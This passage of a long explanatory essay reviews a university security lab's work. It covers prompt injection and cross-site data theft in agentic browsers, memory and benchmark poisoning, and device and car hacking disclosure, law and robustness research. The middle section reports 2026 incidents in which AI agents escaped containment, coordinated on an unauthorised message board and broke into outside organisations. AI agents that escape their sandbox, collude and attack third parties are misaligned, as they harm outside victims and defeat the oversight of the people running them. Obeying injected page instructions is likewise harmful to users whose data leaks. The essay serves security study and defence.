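Atlas in Agent Mode met all the conditions, and the researchers completed the theft in both directions, using their own pages and what they call a simplified injection. Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet met every condition except a working injection. In the simplest test, the user told the agent to do whatever the page specified, and these three refused to follow the page's instructions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner didn't try more sophisticated injections, so the refusals show only that a crude attempt failed. The model's training protected these three browsers, whereas an ordinary browser relies on a fixed rule.

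Small changes to a product can remove a layer of protection. When the experiments began, Gemini couldn't type into pages. Google then added that ability to Chrome by releasing Auto Browse.

The other browsers were safer because their agents could do less. Firefox sends its model only the text of the outer page, inside a fixed request that the user can see, so an iframe's content never reaches the model. This protection doesn't depend on how the model behaves. The restriction in Atlas's ordinary mode seems less reliable. Atlas sometimes included text from iframes in early trials but later consistently left it out, which suggests that the limit came from the model's behaviour.

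The count of four risky browsers depends on which boundary one tests. Copilot couldn't read iframes but was the only agent that freely read several tabs from different sites at once. It couldn't act on any page, so an attacker would have had trouble getting the data out. Claude for Chrome had the most dangerous ability, which was to run its own code inside any page, including an iframe from another site. The researchers used this to make an embedded page alter the page around it, though only after a user had confirmed the action. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could also read passwords displayed as dots.

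Another weakness doesn't require an injection. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) explains that an agentic browser keeps a history of the user's instructions, the agent's observations and its replies, and uses it as context for later answers. Near the end of the experiments, Comet could list seven animals that Alice liked, collected from pages on different domains. A fake banking site could put a false telephone number into this history, and the agent might later give the number to a user who asked how to call the bank, even if it had recognised the site as a fraud at the time. According to the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems*, members of the lab followed this up in July 2026 with *Bad Memory*, which found that injections planted in an agent's memory files could affect later sessions as well as the current one.

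### What the browser companies replied

Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave all seven companies more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the paper calls thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include an end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic and Firefox didn't reply. The paper says Perplexity hadn't replied either, but according to the University of Washington's news release, Perplexity declined the report, so its reply may have come later.

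OpenAI's objection is partly fair, because a simplified injection on a researcher's own page doesn't show how often a real attacker would succeed against the product. But the researchers were reporting a different fault, which is that nothing in the browser stops a successful injection from reaching other sites. A company can fix that without waiting for someone to perfect the injection. Microsoft helped fund the study through gifts to the researchers, and its browser came out among the safer ones, although the paper reports Copilot's free access to tabs.

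The security company Trail of Bits had reached a similar diagnosis in January 2026. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* demonstrated data theft from agentic browsers and recommended extending the same-origin policy to agents. The company didn't name the products because the vendors had declined to coordinate the disclosure.

Applying the policy strictly would make the agents much less useful. An agent that plans a holiday has to carry dates and prices from one site to another, which the policy prevents websites from doing. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest using a separate agent for each site, recording where each piece of information came from, limiting where it may go, and reserving sensitive actions for people. Google already limits Gemini to sites related to the task, but the researchers couldn't tell how the browser decides what is related, or whether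 a malicious page could influence the decision. Nobody had a complete answer by the spring of 2026. "Browser agents aren't ready for the public," Kohlbrenner said in the university's release. In the paper, the researchers advise people to avoid them for now, but on their web page for general readers they advise only caution, with a particular warning about Claude for Chrome.

The lab has since worked with Iqbal's group again, training a model to predict which data requests a user would approve. This could spare people many of the permission dialogs that IsolateGPT depends on, but it again leaves a security decision to a machine-learning model. Roesner and Kohno also studied a way to corrupt agents that rewrite their own code. Such an agent keeps the changes that improve its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. In September 2026, they reported that a poisoned benchmark could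 make several research systems tend to write insecure code on unrelated tasks.

### When the agent is the intruder

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined in the attack. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

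The 2026 incidents are a hard test of the lab's approach because the models carried out the break-ins themselves. In the plugin and browser studies, a person or company attacks through a model that follows the wrong instructions, and Wu and colleagues explicitly trust the model not to intend harm.

Much of the approach still applies. A barrier that stops an agent from contacting an outside server works the same way whether an injected email or the agent's own plan prompted the attempt. The agents' message board was also the kind of uncontrolled channel that a hub is meant to prevent. But IsolateGPT would need changes. Its hub uses a language model to make the plan and to judge which requests are suspicious, and those judgements are of little use if that model is misbehaving. A person also could not sensibly approve 70,000 messages one by one.

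Roesner discussed the break-ins in UW News' *Q&A* (2026), an interview with five UW researchers. She found them somewhat alarming because companies were building complex, connected systems "seemingly run without much in the way of standard safeguards and auditing", not because of a hypothetical runaway AI. She added that the results were unsurprising to security experts.

This view has good support. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, and OpenAI's agents could communicate although they were supposed to be isolated. Noah Smith, UW's vice provost for AI, pointed out in the same interview that Anthropic's own later analysis had found the behaviour to depend heavily on the tools and access the models had. He argued that we know too little about the containment to draw conclusions from the models' escape. Engineers also know how to build stronger containment and can test it before switching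 a model on, whereas nobody can yet predict reliably what a model will do in a new situation.

The other reading is that the incidents were failures of alignment, the effort to make a model's goals and behaviour match what people want. A gap in the sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them took part in an attack on another company. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their test was scored. A better-aligned model might not have used the gap. Models also keep getting better at finding weaknesses, so a sandbox that is adequate this year may not contain the next model.

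The lab's experiments give this second reading some support. About four fifths of the attacks on VanillaGPT failed although it had no isolation, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's training. In three of the browsers, only the model's refusals stopped the simple injection. Security researchers usually reply that an attacker can keep rewording an injection until one gets through, so a model that usually refuses is not a barrier. This is a strong argument against relying on training alone but a weaker one against using it as a second layer, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner themselves call model-level defences crucial.

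In October 2026, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*, which sets out both readings and calls for better alignment and stronger containment. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Earlence Fernandes, who worked on the stop-sign stickers at UW and is now at the University of California San Diego.

The letter asks organisations that build or test models capable of cyberattacks to immediately contain them far more securely, and to keep them disconnected from the internet by default. It also proposes an international body to set standards for alignment and containment and record containment failures. Organisations would have to report these failures to the body, and the reports would eventually become public.

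For models that do need the internet, the letter connects the two readings by proposing that how much a containment system lets a model do should depend on how well people can predict what the model will do with that freedom. Browser agents are difficult to judge by this standard because they must be online to be useful, routinely read text from strangers, and are often already logged into the user's email.

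## Disclosure, repair, law and regulation

Researchers who attack a product have to decide whom to tell, how much detail to publish and how long to wait. The defibrillator and car teams made these decisions quite differently, and the stop-sign team had no particular manufacturer to tell. Roesner and Kohlbrenner could warn seven browser companies before publishing because each had engineers who could change its product.

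### Announcing a flaw in a heart device

In his talk on the lab's methods, Kohno said the defibrillator team worried that reporters might exaggerate the danger and frighten patients, or that the industry and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, might ignore the result. Hyping the attack would get the industry's attention but also alarm patients. If the researchers avoided the press, a sensational story could still spread without their input, and the industry might still do nothing.

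The researchers decided to approach respected news outlets before publication and play down the story. They emphasised that the devices save lives and that the risk to patients was low, and they prepared a list of questions and answers for anyone who searched online. They avoided words such as "hacker", "attacker" and "malicious" with the press. The paper named the Maximo DR but omitted details that an attacker would need. Kohno also advised other researchers to keep talking to manufacturers and regulators after publication, since a paper alone doesn't make a device safer.

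The clearest link between the attack and later regulation is a 2012 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report cited researchers' demonstrations on defibrillators and insulin pumps, and recommended that the FDA do more about deliberate attacks. The FDA issued draft guidance the next year and a final version in October 2014. The guidance, which was not legally binding, asked manufacturers to consider security during design and to describe the risks and safeguards when applying to sell a device. In December 2016, the FDA issued further nonbinding guidance for devices already in use.

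Two of the team's three senior researchers also went to work for the agency. Maisel joined in 2010 as deputy director for science at its device centre, and Fu became its acting director of medical device cybersecurity in 2021. The regulators certainly knew about the work, but these appointments don't prove that any particular rule came from the 2008 paper.

Congress turned the advice into a legal duty in a spending law signed in December 2022. The new section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act took effect on 29 March 2023. When a manufacturer applies to sell a new "cyber device", meaning one with software that can connect to the internet and might be open to attack, it now has to:

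- submit a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for disclosing them
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and provide updates and patches
- list the software components in the device, including those from other suppliers

The FDA interprets "connect to the internet" broadly. Its 2025 guidance includes devices that communicate by magnetic induction, which older implants use over short distances. But the cybersecurity requirement applies to new applications to the FDA, so it doesn't change implants that patients already have. It also leaves open how to block attackers while still giving emergency doctors access.

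The statute is weaker evidence of the 2008 paper's influence than the 2012 report is, because Congress had plenty of other reasons to act by 2022. These included years of other research on medical devices and many ransomware attacks on hospitals, in which criminals lock computers and demand payment.

### General Motors' slow repair

The car team told General Motors (GM) and federal regulators about the attack but didn't name the company publicly. GM learned of it in the spring of 2010, according to *Millions of General Motors' cars were vulnerable to hackers* (Cluley, 2015). Business Insider's *It took GM 5 years to fix a vulnerability* reports that the name and some details were kept secret to prevent malicious imitation. Koscher added in Softpedia's *2009 Chevy Impala owners will be very surprised* that the team didn't think the industry was ready to produce a quick fix. Naming the company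 would have alerted attackers to the flaw while owners could do little about it.

In 2011, GM and the phone company Verizon tried to stop the cars' OnStar telematics units from connecting to any server that GM didn't own. The block would have kept a hijacked unit from downloading the attacker's main program, but it wouldn't have corrected the faulty code in the car. It failed, for reasons that Softpedia doesn't explain.

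GM took nearly five years to complete the repair, though reports differ on when it finished. Business Insider dates the repair to late 2014, while Softpedia describes an update sent over the air in early 2015. A television demonstration by DARPA, the US military's research agency, supports the later date. In Fox News' *Is OnStar still susceptible to remote hack attacks?*, John Launchbury of DARPA said the demonstration used an unmodified system over a public mobile network. The crew had filmed it only weeks before the broadcast in February 2015. GM told Fox News that it was addressing the weaknesses but didn't confirm that it had finished.

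*UW CSE's and UCSD's original car hack "far ahead of its time"* (2015), an Allen School News summary of an investigation by *Wired*, attributes the delay more to an unprepared industry than to negligence. This explains a slow start better than it explains a five-year wait, because several of the repairs suggested in the 2011 paper needed no new technology. However, GM still needed a way to install them in millions of cars already on the road.

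*Wired* published its account of the Jeep attack on 21 July 2015, and Fiat Chrysler announced its recall three days later, according to an update to Hackett's *Wired Jeep hack* (2015). It was the first time a carmaker had recalled vehicles to fix a cybersecurity problem, according to the Associated Press report summarised in UC San Diego CNS's *Five Years On, Car Hacking Research Still Triggering Alarms*. By then, Koscher had changed his mind and favoured going public.

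Comparing Fiat Chrysler's three days with GM's five years exaggerates the effect of publicity. Miller and Valasek had warned Fiat Chrysler months before the article, and by 2015 carmakers had had five years to learn from the Impala. Fiat Chrysler had also only announced a recall in those three days, and still had to repair the cars. Still, GM could take as long as it liked because its customers didn't know about the vulnerability.

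Most researchers now use a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the manufacturer privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. An older term was "responsible disclosure", but Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) point out in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* that this name favours one view of what responsible behaviour is. A manufacturer may think it irresponsible to publish before a repair is ready, while a customer may think it irresponsible to wait.

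### How much the car research changed

UW's and Kohno's own accounts credit the car research with several changes in industry and government. The evidence for these links varies:

| Later development | Evidence of a link to the car research |
|---|---|
| GM's repair | The team reported this flaw to GM |
| Security teams at GM and other carmakers | White says the research led to them |
| A research division for electronic systems at the US road-safety agency | White says the research led to it, and the team had briefed federal regulators |
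| A task force at SAE, an engineers' association | Kohno lists it as an effect |
| $60 million from DARPA for vehicle security | Kohno lists it as an effect, and DARPA later demonstrated an attack on OnStar |
| ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard (2021) | It came later and deals with similar problems |
| UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity (in force from 2021) | It came later and deals with similar problems |

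The repair is the only change that the research almost certainly caused, because GM had no other known reason to fix that flaw. The evidence for the next four links comes mainly from the researchers or their university, who have an interest in the answer but were also well placed to know. UC San Diego CNS is more cautious and says only that new standards, organisations and government programmes appeared in the decade after the 2010 paper.

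ISO/SAE 21434 describes how carmakers should analyse threats and manage risks from a car's first design until it goes out of use. It requires a carmaker and its suppliers to agree who does which part of the security work. Such an agreement might have prevented the mismatch over message length that let attackers break into the Impala's computers by phone.

UN Regulation 155 gives these practices legal force in the countries that apply it. Before getting approval for a new type of vehicle, a carmaker must show the authorities that it has a working system for managing cybersecurity, including risks from its suppliers. The European Union applied the rule to new types from July 2022 and to all new vehicles from July 2024. The United States doesn't apply it because carmakers there certify their own vehicles, so American car owners don't have the same legal protection.

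Both documents fit the 2011 findings well, but they would also fit the Jeep attack, which was more recent and had led to a recall. The UW and San Diego researchers probably helped start the process that led to these rules, but it is much harder to show that the rules would have been different without their work.

### Whether to tell patients

Disclosure is easiest to justify when it leads to a repair. Kohno, the computer scientist Yasemin Acar and the philosopher Wulf Loh created a scenario in which no repair is possible. They modelled this and their other scenarios on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless an operator diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

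In their medical scenario, researchers find a flaw in a wireless implant. The manufacturer has gone out of business, so nobody can update the software, but patients still use the device and new patients are still receiving it. There is no chance that anyone will exploit the flaw, and publishing it would teach the field nothing. If the researchers tell the government and the healthcare industry, the news will reach the public, so they must choose between telling everyone and telling nobody. If patients learn of the flaw, some may have the implant removed or refuse it out of fear, even though it adds ten years to a patient's life.

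**Consequentialist reasoning** judges an action by its results. Suppose disclosure leads 20 patients to give up the implant, losing 200 years of life in total, and makes other patients anxious. Suppose also that no attack would ever happen. Disclosure then makes nobody safer, so the researchers should stay silent if the aim is the greatest overall health. In a more realistic case with some chance of an attack, disclosure would have to save about 20 similar patients to make up for the loss.

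However, the result depends on what counts as a benefit. Kohno and colleagues distinguish versions of utilitarianism, a form of consequentialism, that count happiness, satisfied preferences or objective goods such as health. If nearly all the patients would want to know about a flaw in the devices implanted in them, a version that counts preferences could favour disclosure even though disclosure shortens some lives.

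**Deontological reasoning** starts from duties and rights. In the Kantian version that Kohno and colleagues use, people can reason about their own lives, and others have a duty to respect that ability. A patient can't give informed consent to an implant if researchers hide a known flaw, so the researchers should disclose it even if they expect some patients to make a bad decision. Researchers who disclose it only to get a publication have done what duty requires but haven't acted morally in Kant's sense.

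Kohno and colleagues don't say which framework is right, and they simplify both to make the contrast clear. They suggest the exercise could help reviewers at security conferences, who sometimes disagree about whether a study was ethical without noticing that one side is weighing harms and the other is defending rights.

Kohno based the scenario partly on the 2008 defibrillator study, in which the decision about disclosure was easier. Medtronic was still in business, later devices could be made safer, and the field had much to learn. The researchers also had more than two options, so they could tell patients that the flaw existed without telling attackers how to exploit it.

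The GM case is closer to a real dilemma. A consequentialist could defend the team's silence in 2010, since the attack was hard to copy and owners had no repair to ask for. But that defence assumed GM would use the time to fix the cars, so it weakened with each year that passed without a fix. A deontologist could have objected from the start that drivers had a right to know about a flaw in their brakes, and that some might have chosen to have the telematics unit disconnected.

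### No manufacturer to notify

No carmaker was known to use either of the stop-sign team's classifiers, so there was no product to recall and no company to give a deadline for a fix. When the team published the method, developers of image-recognition software learned about the weakness at the same time as attackers.

As in the implant scenario, nobody could issue a patch, but here the field learned something from publication. A developer can retrain a model to resist one set of stickers, but an attacker who knows the new model can compute another. Private notice therefore makes more sense for a particular product than for the general weakness. When Wang and colleagues later hid a stop sign from a commercially available car, there was a manufacturer to notify.

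The rules for cars and medical devices mostly assume that a manufacturer can find a flaw and repair it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more specific about machine learning. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks that the article names, including adversarial examples and corruption of the training data. The article doesn't set a minimum score, such as the share of altered stop signs a model must recognise.

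Under the EU AI Act as adopted, Article 15 applies directly to an AI system in a medical device if the device needs an outside body's approval before it goes on sale. It doesn't apply directly to cars. The Act puts vehicles on a separate list of products with their own approval rules, and the European Commission only has to take requirements like those in Article 15 into account when it writes new rules under vehicle laws. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to that list.

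A law that came into force in July 2026 also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The European rule that mentions adversarial examples doesn't directly cover the stop-sign attack. Cars are covered by Regulation 155, which concentrates on threats that arrive through networks, software updates and physical ports. A carmaker could include stickers on road signs in the risk assessment that the regulation requires, and a careful one probably should. In the United States, draft FDA guidance from January 2025 mentions inputs designed to deceive a medical device's model, but as a draft it imposes no duty.

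### Is a sticker a hack?

Rules for manufacturers don't settle what the law can do about someone who puts stickers on a stop sign to fool a machine-learning system. The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which Congress passed after President Reagan was alarmed by *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who breaks into a military computer. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) examined whether the CFAA covers attacks on machine learning. Ryan Calo and David O'Hair, who were at UW's law school, wrote it with co-authors including three of the stop-sign researchers, Evtimov, Fernandes and Kohno. The final version appeared in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal in 2019.

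The CFAA protects almost any computer connected to interstate commerce. One part forbids access "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Another forbids knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damaging a protected computer without authorization. If the computer doesn't belong to the government, the law usually also requires some further harm, such as an injury or a loss of at least $5,000.

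Calo and colleagues imagined an engineer at a driverless-car company who discovers how to alter a stop sign so that a car speeds up. Her boss takes his own cars off the road and alters the signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars misses a sign and hits another vehicle, injuring someone.

A prosecutor could argue that the boss transmitted information from the sign to the car and endangered the public. Courts had already interpreted "transmission" broadly. In *United States v. Mitra*, the court applied the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to a man who had jammed a police radio system with a radio signal. If the boss had caused the same crash by breaking into the car's software, the CFAA would almost certainly apply.

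The defendant could answer that he hadn't bypassed any security. A car's camera is supposed to capture whatever is on the street, and it seems a stretch to call a change to the scenery a transmission of code. He also hadn't damaged the detector, which worked as it had been trained to. In *United States v. Kane*, a gambler had found a sequence of buttons that triggered a win on a video poker machine. The court treated the machine as a protected computer but wouldn't apply the CFAA to him, because he hadn't bypassed any security measure.

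Calo and colleagues found both arguments plausible, and worried about the consequences of accepting either one. If altering a sign counts as hacking, wearing make-up that fools face recognition might too. Physical harm doesn't separate the two cases, because a sticker may harm nobody and make-up could help a thief. At an airport, where the government owns the computers, a traveller wearing such make-up could break the law without causing any harm. The CFAA also punishes attempts, so it is unclear whether someone who alters a sign has attempted to attack every car that passes, including those with human drivers.

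The uncertainty also affects researchers, because the CFAA has no exemption for them. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2020), a Berkeley Technology Law Journal podcast interview, O'Hair gave the example of a researcher testing whether a housing website discriminates, who may need to create fictitious profiles and so break the site's terms of service. Calo recalled a prominent journalist who joked, while explaining how she investigated such systems, that she was probably violating federal law. She investigated them anyway, but he thought others might not have.

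The Supreme Court removed part of this uncertainty in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The court held, six to three, that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because that means obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits, not using permitted access for a bad purpose. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down.

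The decision helps researchers who send unusual questions to a model they are allowed to use. It helps less when a website's terms forbid testing, because the court left open whether a contract can make access unauthorized or only a technical barrier can. In 2022, the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but the policy doesn't stop companies from suing.

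*Van Buren* doesn't settle the case of the stop sign, because the court interpreted the statute's rule about access, and the prosecutor would probably rely on its rule about damage. But the court described the harms the statute covers as technological, such as corrupted files. A sticker doesn't corrupt files, so the decision probably makes the prosecutor's argument somewhat harder.

Calo debated the remaining question with Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, in the UW Tech Policy Lab's *Is tricking a robot hacking?* (2024). Calo wanted Congress to revise the CFAA and protect research explicitly. Cohn preferred a simpler rule, under which tricking a computer would never count as exceeding one's authority. Calo asked whether she would defend someone who caused a pile-up in San Francisco by altering a stop sign. She replied that this could be made illegal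 without calling it hacking.

Cohn's answer works well for the stop sign. Defacing one is already illegal, whether a person or a camera reads it, and someone who causes a crash by doing so can face more serious charges. It works less well for tricks that break no other law, such as planting false examples in a public collection that a bank uses to train a credit model, although fraud laws may cover some of those.

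Neither proposal would by itself make a car harder to fool. The CFAA does not make a company liable for designing a vulnerable product. Calo and colleagues suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, which already pursues companies for inadequate security, could treat selling a product that is too easy to trick as an unfair business practice. They acknowledged that someone would first have to set the threshold for "too easy."

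## What the security approach changed in robustness research

A regulator deciding when a product is "too easy" to trick would need to measure robustness, a model's ability to stay correct when its inputs change. By 2018 machine-learning researchers had a standard measure, but it applied only to an attacker who can change every pixel of an image slightly and do nothing else, a description that fits hardly any real attacker.

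The UW group and its partners can claim some credit for four changes in how researchers study robustness: defining attackers by what they can do, attacking physical objects, testing those attacks under approximate field conditions, and examining the whole system as well as the model. Others had most of these ideas first or reached them independently.

### What a limit on pixels leaves out

The standard measure works like a game. The attacker receives a random test image x with the correct label y. She may add any perturbation δ whose size stays below a limit ε, and she picks the one that raises the model's loss L the most:

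δ<sub>adv</sub> = the δ with ‖δ‖ < ε that maximises L(x + δ, y)

Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still labels correctly. A typical limit is 8/255, which means that no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

These rules are precise, so researchers can compare defences. But the limit has little to do with what people notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting a whole image by one pixel looks subtle to a person but usually counts as a large change. Along a sharp edge between black and white, the shift changes pixels by 255 steps, more than 30 times the limit.

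The limit also bears little relation to what an attacker can do. The stop-sign stickers turned patches of a red sign black and white, changing some colour values by far more than 8 steps. A model could have perfect robust accuracy at that limit and still classify the stickered sign as a speed limit sign.

The stop-sign team defined its attacker by what she could reach and what people might find suspicious, rather than by a fixed limit on the change. This way of describing an attacker was more than ten years old. In *Can machine learning be secure?* (2006), Marco Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, classified attacks on learning systems by whether the attacker corrupts the training data or only sends inputs to the finished model, whether she wants one particular error or any error, and whether she wants harmful inputs to get through or legitimate ones to fail.

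*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), which Battista Biggio and colleagues first presented in 2013, explicitly states the adversary's goal, knowledge and capability and bases its attack on them. Research of this kind developed around spam and malware, where attackers already existed. Gilmer and colleagues, citing *Wild Patterns* (2017), a ten-year review by Biggio and Fabio Roli, note that most later work on small image changes had little connection to this earlier research. The stop-sign team deserves credit for bringing an old kind of threat model to image recognition, where most papers had not used one.

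Gilmer and colleagues extended Barreno's classification by asking what the attacker may submit, and looked for a realistic case of each kind:

| What the attacker may submit | Realistic case |
|---|---|
| An ordinary input with a change that nobody can detect | None found |
| An ordinary input with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
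| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Spam, or malware that still has to run |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

In the boxing case, the viewers are on the attacker's side and will put up with odd cropping or a thick border, so she has no reason to keep the change small. The rules in most defence papers came closest to the first row, the only row without a realistic case.

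Recent papers describe attackers in the older style. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, sets out the goal, knowledge and capabilities of an attacker who plants misleading pop-ups in web pages. But Biggio's group used the same headings in 2013, so they are not evidence of UW's influence in particular.

### Physical objects and field tests

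Two physical attacks from 2016, Kurakin's printed images and Sharif's eyeglass frames, preceded the stop-sign work, and Athalye's group reached the averaging step independently. The stop-sign team contributed an object that kept working as an attack across large changes in distance and angle, and a two-stage test that other groups could repeat.

The stop sign soon became a standard illustration. Gilmer and colleagues wrote in July 2018 that an altered street sign was perhaps the most common scenario that defence papers used to motivate their work. They counted well over fifty papers that followed the pixel-limit rules, and knew of no applied work that had used those rules to secure a real system. So papers cited the stop sign as motivation but tested their defences against changes much fainter than the stickers.

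Field testing continued, mainly among people who study driving. Wang's group, for example, moved from filming roadside signs to testing commercial cars. Elsewhere, only a minority of researchers did field tests. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 88 papers on attacks on machine learning, or defences against them, at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only 20 percent experimented on a real machine-learning system, while 63 percent used image data and 89 percent considered only neural networks. One would expect realistic tests to be most common at security conferences.

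Physical attacks haven't persuaded many companies either. *Ares* (2022), which presents a tool for simulating attackers and defenders, reports that practitioners still found the threat unconvincing. It quotes the remark "This looks futuristic" from an earlier survey of organisations.

### Knocking over the sign

Gilmer and colleagues asked why an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign would use stickers. The attacker could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of a different sign, or knock it down, all without knowing anything about machine learning. Stickers take expertise to design and may not transfer to the model in a real car, whereas a sign lying on the ground goes undetected from every angle, in any light and by every make of car. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs even if nobody attacks them.

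They also questioned whether a carmaker should want a defence that makes a classifier resist tiny perturbations but do worse on ordinary signs.

This is the brake-line objection applied to road signs. The San Diego and UW researchers answered the original objection by taking over a car remotely, but nobody has done the equivalent for stickers, which someone still has to put on each sign in person.

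Stickers do have some advantages over knocking a sign down. Drivers can see that a sign is down, so people report it and the city replaces it. A stickered sign still works for human drivers, who may take the stickers for graffiti, so it could stay up for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack may last longer and be easier to deny. Stickers also affect only vehicles that rely on a vulnerable model, whereas a missing sign endangers everyone at the junction. That would suit the imagined boss who wanted a competitor's cars to crash. Stickers may also give a car a false instruction, such as a higher speed limit, while a missing sign gives it none.

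All of this assumes the stickers work, but attacks of this kind mostly failed in the tests on commercial cars. So Gilmer and colleagues are right about sabotage, at least for now.

The stickers are easier to defend as an experiment on the model. They showed that a classifier could do well on its test images and still fail on a sign that any driver can read. A developer learns nothing about the classifier from knocking over a sign, because the classifier never gets an image of the sign. Developers would also want to know whether models for other tasks have the same weakness, including tasks with no physical object for an attacker to knock over.

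### The system around the model

Two members of the stop-sign team, Evtimov and Kohno, largely accepted the criticism. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) describe what they learned from attacking deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. Evtimov did the work while at Microsoft Research, where their four co-authors were based. The team had full access to the systems and found, as Gilmer had argued, that attacks cruder than adversarial examples were more likely and just as hard to stop.

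Many of the weaknesses lay in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If the first model let through an input it should have rejected, the next one received data unlike anything in its training and behaved unpredictably. Making each model more accurate didn't fix this. The Impala's flaws had similarly clustered at the boundaries between different suppliers' code.

The systems also allowed defences that a lone model lacks. Even attackers who knew every component and every parameter seldom succeeded on the first try, so a system could lock out anyone who sends several bad inputs in a row. On video, physical adversarial objects fooled the model in some frames but not others, and a system could treat that inconsistency as a sign of an attack. Evtimov and colleagues judge such defences by how much effort they add for the attacker, called the "work factor", a principle they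 took from a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder on protecting information in computers.

Other standard remedies were harder to apply. A web form can remove dangerous characters before it passes text to a database. The equivalent for a car would be to ignore printed or projected pictures of road signs, but the large public training sets don't label a picture of a sign differently from a real one. Updating a model was also slow. If other software had stored the old model's outputs, engineers had to keep that model running alongside its replacement until the new one had produced enough data. Evtimov and colleagues therefore preferred to leave the model unchanged and surround it with separate checks that engineers could replace quickly.

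The paper gives no measurements and doesn't name the systems, so readers can't check its observations. Apruzzese's group, which included people from Meta, Norton and the security company Robust Intelligence, supplied some of the missing evidence.

One of their cases was Facebook's defence against spam, which used several layers of checks rather than a single classifier. A spammer first had to get past checks for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual patterns of activity. A content classifier of the kind researchers usually attack examined only the posts that passed these checks. A spammer whose post disappeared couldn't tell which layer had caught it, so repeated guessing was much less useful.

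Their second case was a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and was unsure about 9,174 that imitated the most popular targets. Two of the researchers looked through about half of these until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping it (20). Phishers have used tricks like these for decades, and none of them requires the attacker to calculate how each pixel affects the model, which is what "computing gradients" means in the paper's title.

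Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't prove how anyone made these pages. Their sample also contains only pages that left the detector unsure, so it misses any page that fooled the detector completely. Their search of the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports, avoids this problem but covers only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. It returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

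The third case was a 2021 contest to disguise phishing pages from seven detectors. Researchers often measure an attack's efficiency by the number of queries it uses. The winners used the fewest, 320, but they were two specialists who finished on the last of 42 days. A contestant working alone used 608 queries and had finished by day 12. In the slides for their conference talk, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese's group argue that threat models should count human effort, and that a defence can be worth having even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge.

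Later papers have taken up the point about gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) uses it to argue that resource-intensive defenses against such attacks bring little benefit in network intrusion detection software. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) partly answers the point. An attacker without gradients can make random changes and keep whichever works best, which is a slower version of the same search. A test with gradients can therefore quickly show what a patient attacker might achieve. It does not show whether an attacker would go to that trouble when a simpler method, such as blurring a logo, works.

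The UW group can fairly claim that it was early to argue for judging the whole system, and it kept to this view in later work such as IsolateGPT, which assumes that an attacker may take over an app's model. Apruzzese's group reached a similar position largely from industry experience. They also found signs of uptake in a growing number of papers whose attackers ignore the model and reach their goal through another part of the system. In one, the attack exploits the step that shrinks an image before the model receives it, so the model receives a different picture and labels that one correctly. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) cites both Gilmer's paper and Evtimov's, which is some evidence that people working on threat models had read them.

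### An attacker who knows the defence

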